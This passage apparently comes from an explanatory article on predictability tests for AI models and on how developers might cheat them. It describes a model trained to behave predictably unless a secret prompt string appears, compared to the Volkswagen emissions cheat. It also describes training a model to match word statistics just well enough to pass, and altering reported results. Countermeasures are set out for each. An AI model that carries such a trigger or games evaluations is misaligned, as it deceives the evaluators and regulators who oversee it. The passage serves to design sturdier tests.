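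A skill score would expose this. The average answer had a KL divergence of 0.193 before the training and 0.007 after it, so the developer's skill falls from 0.53 to zero. A reply to Turner described a subtler version, in which a developer trains a model to match simple statistics on which words tend to follow which, just closely enough to pass. Turner thought this would badly damage the model's performance. An evaluator could also check for it by using a table of those statistics as the baseline.

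Another reply suggested a trick that skill scores might not catch. A developer could train the model to be simple and predictable unless the prompt begins with a secret string, pass the test, and then add the string to every prompt after release. Volkswagen similarly built diesel cars that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Turner said this possibility did concern him. To guard against the trick, an evaluator could take test prompts from the deployed system, including any text the developer adds to what users write.

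Chan warns that a developer who runs the tests could also alter the results, rather than the model, to match its predictions, so the regulator should run the tests or check how the developer reports them. Heavier penalties for underestimating danger would tempt developers to overestimate it every time. Chan suggests looking for consistent overestimates across several tests and judging the reasoning behind each prediction as well as its accuracy.

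Even without any cheating, a predictable model can be harmful. A developer who correctly predicts that a model will help with an attack 30% of the time gets a KL divergence of zero, the best possible score. Turner accepted this and intended his test to measure only predictability, leaving safety to other tests. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, training for predictability made leaks more likely, which is a reason to run both kinds of test after any such training.
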